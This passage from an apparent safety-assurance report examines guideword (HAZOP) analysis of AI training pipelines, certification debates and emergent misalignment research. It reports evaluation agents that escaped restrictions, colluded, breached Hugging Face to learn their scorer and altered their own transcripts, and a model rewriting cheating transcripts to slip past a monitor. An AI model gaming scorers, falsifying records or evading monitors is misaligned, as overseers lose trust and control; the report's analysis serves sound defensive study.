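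Here AS WELL AS means that the grader received the reasoning as well as the answer. The pharmacy team might have missed this, because none of its four parameters for the node covers what the grader can see. Anthropic checks its training tasks for exploitable rewards and for mismatches between prompt and reward. These checks found many problems before training but missed some, and the company has not measured how effective they are. Anthropic thinks it plausible that showing the grader the reasoning affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets, but does not know how much.

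Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the error. With 8% of episodes affected, the audit formula gives a 1 − 0.92^100, or 99.98%, chance of seeing at least one. If the error had affected one episode in 10,000, the chance would have been only 1%, and raising it to 95% would have required inspecting about 30,000 inputs.

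Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also proposes a more direct check, altering only the reasoning in an episode to see whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. It adds that the inspection would work only if the inspector knew that exposed reasoning was a fault.

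### What brought the faults to light

| Incident | Node and guideword | Effect predictable? | What revealed it | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward, 2019 | Reinforcement learning, REVERSE | No, gibberish was likelier | The finished model | Until the run ended |
| Poor summary labels, 2019 | Labelling, LESS | Partly | Study of the summaries and labels | Until after the runs |
| Omitted dataset, Claude Opus 4 | Mixing, PART OF | Mostly | Investigation of behaviour in tests | No dates given |
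| Fictional transcripts, Claude Opus 4 | Collection, AS WELL AS | No | Tests of an early version | No dates given |
| Sycophancy, GPT-4o | Reinforcement learning, AS WELL AS; evaluation, PART OF | Yes | Use after release | Three days |
| Creature metaphors, ChatGPT | Reinforcement learning, AS WELL AS | No | Complaints from users and staff | Some months |
| Exposed reasoning, three Claude models | Reinforcement learning, AS WELL AS | Still unknown | Not explained | Long enough to affect three models |

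In six of the seven cases, people apparently noticed something odd in the model's output and then traced it back to the pipeline. The sample is biased towards tests of the model, which makes them look far more useful than process checks. If a script finds a missing file before training starts, someone restores the file and nobody writes a report. Anthropic fixed numerous problems before training, but its risk update covers them in a single sentence. Faults that neither kind of check detects do not appear in the table.

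Tests of the finished model may never reveal that the reasoning was exposed, because the suspected effect is that the model hides more. An engineer can confirm the fault by looking at what the reward code receives. If process checks were dropped because model tests find most of the known faults, errors of this kind could continue for years.

### The hindsight problem

Every incident in the table has a guideword, but this is weak evidence that the method would have anticipated them, because nearly any event can be given a guideword afterwards. OTHER THAN covers almost anything that differs from the intent. The GPT-4o update fits four others equally well: AS WELL AS because of the extra reward, LESS because the main signal became weaker, PART OF because the tests omitted sycophancy, and EARLY because the company released it before anyone had followed up the testers' doubts. Assigning one of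 these guidewords to the update does not show that a team using the method beforehand would have thought of sycophancy.

Rows 7 and 12 of the pharmacy worksheet resemble the omitted dataset and the reversed reward. Both incidents were public before anyone wrote those rows, so the resemblance is not evidence for the method.

Analyses published before an incident are a fairer test. In 2023, two years before the GPT-4o update, the DeepSTPA paper listed "the developer designs an incomplete reward function" as an unsafe control action. This describes the update quite well, but it would apply equally well if the model had become rude or long-winded, so it gives a developer no particular reason to test for sycophancy.

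A stricter standard counts a row as a prediction only if someone wrote it before the incident and it named a check that the fault would have failed. A row for the omitted dataset would probably meet this standard, because many teams would plan to compare the data with the plan anyway. A row for the reversed reward would meet it only if the check covered the training code as well as the reward model. A row for the creature metaphors would almost certainly not meet it, unless someone had planned to compare the wording of high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

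A worksheet with 130 rows will match more incidents than one with 20, but the extra matches are of little use if the team had no time to act on those rows. Counting only incidents that match one of the team's highest-priority rows would be better.

A developer could run a reasonable trial by sealing the worksheet before training starts and recording every fault that occurs, including those that routine checks catch. People who did not write the worksheet would then try to match the faults to its rows. If someone mixed in a few invented faults and people matched them to rows as often as the real ones, the matches would be meaningless.

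### Models that interfered with their own evaluation

In the incidents so far, developers' choices or mistakes in the pipeline changed the model. In July 2026, models also affected the pipeline. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, which ran as thousands of separate agents, each with its own task. The agents should have had no access to the internet or to each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got around these restrictions, worked together, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

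OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood Research and the independent evaluator METR to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They put much of their joint effort into fooling the program that scored them, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how it worked. Some agents also altered the records of their own actions because they wrongly expected the scorer to read them. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These figures are approximate because the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and their data lacked a small part of the activity.

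A guideword team could have found some of the conditions that led to this. Some of the test tasks turned out to be impossible, which the guideword OTHER THAN covers at the evaluation node. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. "Independence" is already a parameter of the pharmacy company's evaluation node, and a team would have considered its loss.

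The team is much less likely to have named the model as the cause. Worksheets usually list people, equipment or software as causes, and the HILLS guideword PERTURBED covers outside attackers. A HAZOP treats whatever passes through the process as material, such as kerosene, which can corrode a pipe or catch fire but cannot deliberately change a pressure gauge's reading.

Once a model can do something of that kind, the rows of a worksheet are no longer independent. If the pharmacy company's model had altered its transcripts, the second scorer would have read the same false record and agreed with the first. The detection score for that row would then depend on how capable the model is, which is one of the things an evaluation is meant to measure.

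Anthropic ran a similar test. It collected transcripts in which a model had gained reward by cheating and asked Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that Anthropic's training monitor would be less likely to flag them. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged every tested type of cheating as severe. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard, but the same monitor still gave very different results depending on what the model knew about it.

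The July incident also took a long time to recognise. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In early July, agent activity caused an outage. The leaders who handled it did not know how significant the messages were, and the evaluations resumed after repairs. Another alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents' activity. At least two process checks had therefore worked before the attack, but the information did not reach people who understood it. An STPA control diagram would probably have made that missing connection easier to see than a worksheet.

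Hindsight affects this account as well. OpenAI had not been running its reasoning monitors on these evaluations, but it says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that it improved its monitoring for these particular behaviours during the investigation, using what it had learned. If the current system includes those improvements, the claim partly judges the monitor by the incident that shaped it, and is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle a different incident.

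A guideword team can partly account for this by adding the model to the possible causes at the training, evaluation and monitoring nodes. For each check at those nodes, the team should ask whether the model could discover how the check works or change the records it depends on. The team should also decide in advance who must stop a run. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

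## What a finished analysis entitles its authors to claim

Suppose the pharmacy company's team has finished its analysis, recording a decision for all 352 pairings and completing every action, and the engineers have trained the model with every check passing. The sentence reporting this in the safety case could make any of four claims, and the stronger ones need premises that do not come from the worksheet.

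### Four claims

| Claim | What the company would be stating | Further premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | The team considered every listed combination of node, parameter and guideword | The record is honest |
| Identification | The team found every credible deviation in the pipeline | The list covers every way the pipeline can go wrong, and the team recognised each one |
| Execution | The pipeline ran without an uncontrolled deviation | The checks worked, people acted on them, and nothing outside the list went wrong |
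| Behaviour | The trained model has no unidentified hazardous behaviour | The pipeline produces a safe model when it runs as intended |

An outsider can check a team's claim that it examined every pairing of guideword and pipeline step by counting the cells in the analysis table and asking the team about a few of them. This works only if the team also recorded the pairings it dismissed.

The identification claim depends on the list. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on safety functions that use AI, available unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It describes a "fault model", a simplified account of how each element of a system can fail, and lists HAZOP as one way to find the fault model's entries. A team that applies the fault model to every element achieves completeness only at the fault model's level of abstraction.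 The pharmacy team could discuss all 44 pairings for reinforcement learning and still miss a grader that sees the model's reasoning, which would make its identification claim false even though its examination claim was true.

The execution claim is about a single run, so it can be true by luck if the team overlooked a deviation that happened not to occur. It also needs a tolerance, because even if an audit finds no errors in 300 labels, nearly 300 of the 30,000 could still be wrong. The company can claim only that no deviation was large enough for its checks to detect reliably.

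The behaviour claim is about the model rather than the work, and it rules out undiscovered dangerous behaviour. It can still hold when a hazard is known, for example if the company knows that the model confuses two drugs with similar names and sends all questions about them to a pharmacist. A model might have no undiscovered dangerous behaviour even after a faulty run, since some deviations, such as the missing labellers' codes in row 6, leave the current model unchanged. A faultless run is a reason to trust the model only if there is some reason to trust the models that faultless runs produce.

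### The model as a function of the pipeline

A little notation makes the missing premise easier to see. Let *p* be the pipeline as specified, including the data, the base model, the reward, the settings and the order of the steps. Let *s* be the random factors, such as the order in which examples arrive and the words the model happens to try during reinforcement learning. If *T* is the process of training, the trained model is

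*M* = *T*(*p*, *s*).

A deviation replaces *p* with another pipeline *p*′. Each row of the worksheet compares *T*(*p*′, *s*) with *T*(*p*, *s*), and each check is meant to show that *p*′ did not happen. If all the checks work, the company knows that its model is *T*(*p*, *s*). It still doesn't know whether *T*(*p*, *s*) is safe, because every row used the intended run as the standard of comparison.

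The consequence shows up in a simple calculation. Let *q* be the probability of an uncontrolled deviation, *a* the probability of a hazardous model if there is one, and *b* the probability of a hazardous model if there is none. The total probability of a hazardous model is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Suppose *a* is 50% and a good analysis reduces *q* from 30% to 3%.

| Chance of a hazardous model from a faultless run (*b*) | Total before the analysis | Total after the analysis |
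|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.7% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 40.3% |

The analysis was equally good in both rows, but it removed most of the risk in the first and hardly any in the second. The worksheet would look the same in either case. Even a perfect analysis, with *q* at zero, leaves the risk at *b*.

For a refinery, chemistry and trial runs give engineers a good idea of *b*. They know the boiling points of the components of waste solvent, they can calculate how much heat the column needs, and they can run a small version before building the large one. This knowledge is fallible, as ICI found when some of its scaled-up plants performed badly, but it exists before the HAZOP team meets. TR 5469 draws much the same contrast for AI. Where engineers understand the scientific relationship behind a function, they can have a transparent and sufficiently complete model of it and show that it meets safety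 requirements. People often use machine learning where no such model exists.

A training pipeline has no separate specification to fill the gap. TR 5469 explains that the choice of training data and loss function takes the specification's place. There is no separate requirement that the model warn about methotrexate, so nobody can trace that behaviour to one. A theory of training would fill the gap if it predicted behaviour in enough detail, but no such theory exists. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, writes that a model's design determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn".

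Trial runs are more promising. The company could tune a smaller model first, or look at how its last three models turned out, and either would reveal gross errors in *p*. But nobody can yet calculate from a small model's answers whether a larger one will leave out a particular warning, whereas chemical engineers have equations for scaling up from a pilot plant. The best evidence about *T*(*p*, *s*) therefore comes from examining *M* itself, mostly by testing it.

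Acting on the worksheet can even make old evidence about *b* less useful. In conventional software, engineers usually design safeguards for different risks so that they don't interfere, then verify each one separately. TR 5469 warns that training data don't separate this way, because examples added to reduce one risk can affect the safeguards against another. Suppose the team closes a row by adding 500 demonstrations that warn about blood thinners. The model may learn to attach warnings to everything, and customers may stop reading them. Each completed action like this creates a new *p*, and the company has to learn about the new model from the beginning.

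The random factors add a smaller difficulty, because a test result applies only to the model from one run, with one *s*. If the company repeats the run with an identical pipeline, the execution claim may hold for both models, but the second model needs its own tests.

### The older dispute about software

Software engineers have argued about a similar gap for decades. Hardware wears out at measurable rates, whereas software fails because somebody specified or designed it wrongly. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) reports that testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of about one per 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The most critical aircraft software needs a rate of one per billion flying hours. The paper cites an estimate that testing for such a rate would take 114,155 years.

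Standards writers therefore turned to the development process. DO-178B, a 1992 guideline for aircraft software, sets 66 objectives for things such as plans, reviews, tests and traceability. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet all 66, and software at the lowest level with any objectives must meet 28. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems, has four integrity levels, each tied to a range of failure rates, and requires a more rigorous process for the higher ones.

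Habli and colleagues describe a "large inductive gap" between a good process and a low failure rate. They quote Felix Redmill, who wrote in 2000 that the processes assigned to each level reflect value judgements, and that a developer could follow them carefully without achieving the level. They also quote John McDermid, who wrote in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software that fails less often, though he did not consider this assessment conclusive. DO-178B itself states that engineers should not infer a failure rate from a software level.

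In the slides *Scientific Certification*, Rushby sums up the standards' reasoning: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". He sees no causal or evidential link from the prescribed processes to the safety goals. The slides begin with an incident on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Both of its fuel-control computers had faults, and the "healthiest" was supposed to take charge. The one that took charge could not send its output to the rest of the aircraft. The backups did not take over, because the computers did not report that both had failed. Two engines shut down, and the aircraft, critically short of fuel, made an emergency landing in Amsterdam.

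Other critics wanted evidence about the product instead. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, in *On Software Certification*, compare software with a baby walker, whose certification depends on precisely defined tests of the walker with measurable outcomes. Jackson (2013), in *5 criteria for credibility*, says that process arguments work by "delegation" and have "minimal credibility", and that they are acceptable from consumers of software but not from its producers. In the pharmacy's case, the company is a consumer of the base model and the producer of the tuned one. By this standard it could perhaps cite the base model's developer on how that model was made, but for the model it sells it would need better evidence than a list of its own procedures.

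In a later paper, Rushby concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. The process had apparently succeeded in making the code match its requirements, but it took the requirements themselves as given. This finding is relevant to guideword analysis because a guideword team takes the design intent as given in much the same way.

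### What process evidence contributes

The record of aircraft software is also the best argument on the other side. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not ascribed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Rushby accepts that DO-178B seems to work but adds that nobody knows exactly how well or why. The guideline may explain only part of this record, because investigators also study every accident, a few experienced companies build most of the systems, and designs change in steps 10 or 20 years apart. Companies that tune language models have few of these advantages. A process standard for training would have much less accumulated experience behind it, and the pipelines would change between one edition of the standard and the next.

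A second defence does not depend on aviation's record. Rushby points out that some process is necessary to know that *this* version of the code passed *those* tests, and that the tests came from a particular set of requirements. Habli and colleagues build their whole proposal on this role for process, with a main safety argument about the product and a process argument supporting each item of evidence in it. For a set of test results, the process argument covers the testers' competence and independence, how they chose the cases, and whether they ran them on the final version. How rigorous the process argument must be depends on how much confidence the main argument needs from that item.

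Suppose the assessor tests the medicines assistant on 2,000 questions and finds no dangerous answers. If *x* is the true proportion of questions that get a dangerous answer, the chance of finding none is (1 − *x*)^2000. This falls to 5% when *x* is about 0.15%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the proportion is lower than that. At 10,000 questions a day, 0.15% would still be 15 dangerous answers daily. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the assessor would need about 300,000 questions without a dangerous answer.

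The calculation is valid only if the questions are a random sample of what customers ask, the model has not trained on them, the assessor recognises a dangerous answer, and the company releases the model that the assessor tested. All four conditions concern the process. Row 14 of the worksheet, on the shortage of questions about children, addresses the first condition. Row 8, on leaked prompts, addresses the second, and row 15, on an outdated leaflet, addresses the third. The checksum of the live model covers the fourth. A figure of 0.15% would mean very little without these rows.

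Process evidence also removes known causes of failure. TR 5469 calls incorrect labels one of the primary causes of errors in learning, and the labelling rows deal with them directly. Reducing *q* from 30% to 3% is therefore worthwhile, even though the effect on total risk depends on *b*.

Rushby describes a way to give this kind of work a number, using an idea from other researchers. Software is "perfect" if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long anyone uses it. The standard is what its requirements should have been, which may differ from what somebody wrote down. If *P*ₙ is the probability that the software is imperfect and *P*_f the probability that imperfect software fails on a given demand, then

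probability of failure ≤ *P*ₙ × *P*_f.

A good process lowers *P*ₙ, the chance of imperfection, and testing lowers *P*_f. By Rushby's account, nuclear regulators assume that *P*ₙ is 1 and rely on testing to show that *P*_f is below one in 1,000. If they accepted that a good process brought *P*ₙ below one in ten, testing would only need to show that *P*_f is below one in 100. Aircraft regulators rely entirely on the process, and Rushby doubts that it deserves so much trust. From recorded incidents, Rushby estimates a failure rate of perhaps one in ten million hours. Attributing a factor of 1,000 to testing leaves *P*ₙ at about one in 10,000.

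Nobody seriously believes that a language model such as the medicines assistant might never give a dangerous answer, so *P*ₙ is 1 and the company can claim no credit for its process through the first factor. Like the nuclear industry, the company relies entirely on tests, and the process matters because it makes those tests believable. The first factor is more useful for a small conventional program around the model, such as a rule that sends every question about methotrexate to a pharmacist.

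Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, considers it sensible to combine standards compliance with an explicit assurance case. The dispute has not produced a much better answer, and the reasons for combining them are at least as strong for training pipelines.

### What the methods' authors claim

The people who developed the pipeline methods are mostly careful about what they claim, with some lapses. Schmitt and colleagues say the ML FMEA template can support a claim that a team developed its pipeline "with the highest level of rigor". This is close to an execution claim, although a team can work rigorously and still have a deviation. They also say the method is meant to be used within a larger safety management system and safety case, not alone.

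Their summary of good practices goes further, claiming that organisations that follow these practices at each step can create a safer and more reliable system, "minimizing failures and ensuring high-quality performance". "Safer" is reasonable if the practices remove known faults, but "ensuring" is a claim about the model's behaviour, and the paper includes no test of a finished model to support it. In the abstract of the 2026 follow-up, Schmitt and colleagues instead make a claim about the process, promising "auditable, repeatable, and risk-aware development".

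The HILLS paper has a similar tension. Qi and colleagues write that the method "aims to exhaustively cover all potential hazards", which would be at least an identification claim. But they add a third level, inside the network, because the model may still fail after the team has mitigated every deviation in development, which means they accept that *b*, in the notation above, is not zero.

### What the standards require

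Four documents address how much a process analysis proves, and three of them were written for vehicles.

| Document | Analysis of the process | Evidence about the result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Guidance on analysing offline training | Evaluation of the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios |
| TR 5469 (any safety function that uses AI) | Guidewords for fault models; process FMEA of offline training | Tests tied to each identified risk; monitoring in use |
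| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | Safety analysis of data sets | Testing, safety validation and an assurance argument |
| UL 4600 (autonomous vehicles) | Acceptable data, good practice and suitable rigour | Acceptable robustness to variation in the data |

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers functions that work as designed but still prove inadequate, a subject close to the gap between execution and behaviour. According to Schmitt and colleagues, the analysis of offline training appears in Annex D. That annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The evaluation of unknown hazardous scenarios has its own main clause.

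TR 5469 is the only one of the four known to recommend guidewords for this purpose, and it does so in a few lines. Its advice on process FMEA is just as brief: a team can use the method to find and remove sources of bias and limitation in offline training. The report is much more detailed about test data, for which it sets four criteria:

- Every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis has matching data.
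- For each risk, the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it.
- The data for each situation are large and diverse enough to cover the possible states of the trained system.
- The results stay stable under variations that a person would regard as the same case.

For the medicines assistant, the first criterion would expose the lack of questions about children. Under the fourth, the assessor would ask about ibuprofen in several ways and compare the answers. No company could fully meet the third for a language model, because customers can phrase their questions in an unlimited number of ways.

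TR 5469 also describes two ways to gain confidence in a model that learned from data. Engineers can try to extract human-readable knowledge from the model, which is usually harder, or judge its safety indirectly from how developers built it. Most of the report's subsequent advice concerns the indirect way. Even so, the report states that a well-designed data set gives "no guarantee" that training will encode the intended behaviour, and that both systematic and random errors can occur during training. This amounts to an official statement that the execution claim does not establish the behaviour claim.

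The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to impose requirements, whereas its predecessor, TR 5469, only describes options. Work on the first part, which contains the requirements, began in February 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. BSI, the British body, reports no change of scope from the original. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

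ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, has separate clauses on data, verification and validation, safety analysis, and the assurance argument that brings the evidence together. It also covers periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument once the vehicle is in use, and safety analysis based on test results. A pipeline worksheet would fit most naturally under data and safety analysis, so the clauses on verification and validation and on the assurance argument would need other evidence.

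Schmitt and colleagues list four relevant demands in UL 4600. Developers must argue that their testing procedures follow good practice, show suitable rigour in their use of tools and techniques, use acceptable data, and show that the finished function is acceptably robust when the data vary. A worksheet can help with the first three, but the last requires testing the model.

A company that cites its guideword analysis as compliance with any of these documents would therefore be citing only one item among several. Schmitt and colleagues also complain that the standards lack specific techniques for the process, and ML FMEA is their attempt to supply one.

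### Khlaaf's criticism of borrowed techniques

Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023, concludes that FMEA is unsuitable for machine-learning models. Khlaaf argues that AI developers have borrowed safety techniques without noticing what those techniques assume. FMEA comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers know roughly how often. Software failures are systematic, and only a change to the design or documentation can remove their causes. Analyzing the parts one at a time also misses failures that emerge from the whole system.

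In a paper that predates ML FMEA, Khlaaf objects to applying FMEA to components. The objection is weaker against an analysis of the pipeline, because a guideword team looks for systematic faults with causes that an engineer can remove, such as a reversed reward. Khlaaf accepts that such work on the surrounding software matters, and mentions a coding error that caused a vehicle to accelerate uncontrollably. The objection does apply to occurrence scores, which are based on the idea of a known failure rate.

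A more serious objection to guideword analysis is that a system can do harm by doing exactly what its makers wanted. Khlaaf therefore distinguishes a system that meets its intent from one that is safe. For example, a self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn, and it could do so by cutting in front of other drivers. A separate safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit. No list of deviations from the first requirement will produce the second. Likewise, the medicines assistant could answer every question as intended, and customers could come to rely on it and stop seeing their doctors.

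Khlaaf's own proposal begins with the "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system should work properly. A team would describe the users, the application, the interfaces and the groups the system might harm, and then assess the risks of each intended use. For the pharmacy, that might mean adults in one country asking about medicines on a fixed list, with separate assessments for children and for pharmacists who use the tool at work. This would greatly improve the data request and help the company state which use its safety case covers. But it doesn't supply a value for *b*, and Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future research.

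Khlaaf warns that terms from established safety practice can give people a false sense of assurance if the work behind them lacks the usual rigour. The warning applies to every method here, and "HAZOP" is one such term. A plant manager who reads that a system has "passed a HAZOP" will assume the study examined the equipment that is going to run, but a pipeline analysis examines the process used to develop the system.

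### Wording the claim

For the medicines assistant, an overstated claim might read:

> A full HAZOP of our AI system identified every hazard, and our rigorous development process ensures that the assistant is safe for customers.

The team studied the pipeline, so "our AI system" is the wrong name for what it studied. "Identified every hazard" turns a claim to have examined the pipeline into one even stronger than a claim to have identified hazards. The second half of the sentence moves from the process to the model's behaviour without the premise needed to connect them, and the word "ensures" makes that gap easy to miss.

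A claim that the company could defend is longer:

> Six people considered 352 combinations of node, parameter and guideword for the tuning, evaluation and deployment of version 1.0. They did not analyse the training of the base model. The worksheet records a decision for each combination and the smallest fault that each check would reliably detect. During the final run, the checks found three deviations, which the engineers corrected before release. We offer this analysis as a reason to trust the evaluation of version 1.0, not as evidence of how the model will behave outside the evaluation's conditions.

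The company can then use the tests to support a separate claim about behaviour, such as "Assessors found no dangerous answer to 2,000 questions drawn at random from those that customers asked in April. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.15% of such questions would receive one." This is weaker than the full behaviour claim because it limits how often dangerous answers are likely to occur without ruling them out. It also covers only questions like those from April, so it would not apply to questions about a new weight-loss drug that went on sale in May.

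The longer wording is less appealing as marketing, but it is much easier to defend after an accident. A company may truthfully make every statement in it and still have a hazardous model, and researchers have deliberately produced such models in experiments.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who receives a finished worksheet could begin with these questions.

1. Which of the four claims does each sentence of the safety case make? Sentences with "ensures", "confirms" or "therefore safe" deserve the closest reading.
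2. Where does the analysis begin and end, and what does the safety case say about the base model and any purchased data?
3. Why did the team dismiss these five pairings? The assessor should choose them at random and ask two team members separately.
4. Which intents could nobody check, and what measurable substitute did the team use to close those rows?
5. How small a fault could each check miss? Results from planted errors are better evidence than the checker's own opinion.
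6. Did anyone change the data, the reward or the settings after the last full evaluation, perhaps to complete an action on the worksheet?
7. Do the checksums show that customers are using the model that the assessors tested?
8. How did the evaluation prompts come about, who has seen them, and how closely do they resemble real questions?
9. Could the system cause harm while doing exactly what the company intends?
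10. Apart from the worksheet, what reason is there to expect a safe model from a run in which nothing deviates? "Only our test results" is an acceptable answer if the claim about behaviour is no broader than the tests.

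## When the pipeline runs as intended and the model is still hazardous

In several experiments, training went as planned, but the model still behaved in ways nobody had specified. A guideword team reviewing these runs would have found little or no deviation from the plan.

### Fifty models from one pipeline

The oldest of these results concerns ordinary classifiers. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data.

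One of their simplest examples is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/*D* a day, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this rate but not β or *D* separately. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.1, and so does a β of 0.15 with a *D* of 20. In the standard model, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. Both forecasts fit the early data, and the pipeline may return either one, depending on where its search for β and *D* happened to start.

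The researchers then trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a model's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Two models typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary pictures, so they made different mistakes despite their nearly equal scores.

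Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random seed used for their final stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Evidence of such variation in skin-disease models was weaker, since only one skin type showed differences that were hard to attribute to chance. Language models that rated the similarity of two sentences had accuracy scores between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between their gender associations for jobs and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

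A worksheet for the eye-disease model could have included a row applying PART OF to the content of the evaluation. The team would then have asked which cameras the clinics use and whether the test includes them all, and so found the gap in the test. That row would not have led them to consider that two faultless runs could produce models that differ on the missing camera. Any seed is consistent with the design intent, so applying guidewords to the seed setting produces no deviation.

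### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code and expressed goals such as taking over the world. A copy trained on secure code did neither. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

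The measured misalignment rate depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that a rate of 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong answers about cars made suggestions such as robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer would more easily miss, led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, although this may partly reflect how the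 scoring treated absurd replies.

The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Llama-3.1-70B showed a significant effect with one seed but not the other. Some of the difference between seeds may be noise, but it suggests that underspecification can affect whether a model becomes dangerous.

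Other results also vary with the set-up. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27–35% of out-of-domain prompts after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models showed a significant effect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that such rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

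The pharmacy company's check for MORE duration is to stop tuning when results on held-back demonstrations get worse. This would probably not have caught emergent misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, which made only one pass over the data. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment appeared after step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned at least 93% of the task, and nothing suggests that its results on the task got worse after that.

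Stopping earlier would have helped in five of the seven runs that became misaligned, because an earlier copy of the model had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. But the engineers would have needed to test each saved copy on unrelated questions to know when to stop. Early stopping failed for reckless medical advice, which made all 12 models misaligned before they had learned 90% of the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

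A team reviewing training data that contained insecure code or reckless medical advice would have had good reason to object to it. The team would probably have filled in the effect column incorrectly, because "writes insecure code" is a much more obvious prediction than "expresses a wish to take over the world". Still, any of several guidewords would have led the team to the harmful examples, and removing those examples would have prevented the problem.

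Harmless-looking data are a better test. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained several models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and found that this too caused misalignment. Controls showed that the cause was the unpopularity of the tastes. A HAZOP team might have flagged the answers as odd but would have had little reason to call them dangerous.

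### Traits that pass through filtered data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that never mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They tested traits including misalignment and fondness for particular animals.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. A filter rejected anything that was not a correctly formatted list, and 10,000 of the remaining lists became training data for a student that started from the same base model. A control student learned from lists written by a teacher without the instruction.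 Afterwards, the first student often named the teacher's animal as its favourite more often than the control did.

The effect was sometimes very large. When the researchers replaced animals with politicians, one student based on Qwen2.5-7B gave Donald Trump's name in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. Some Qwen students also named their teacher's favourite animal less often than the control did.

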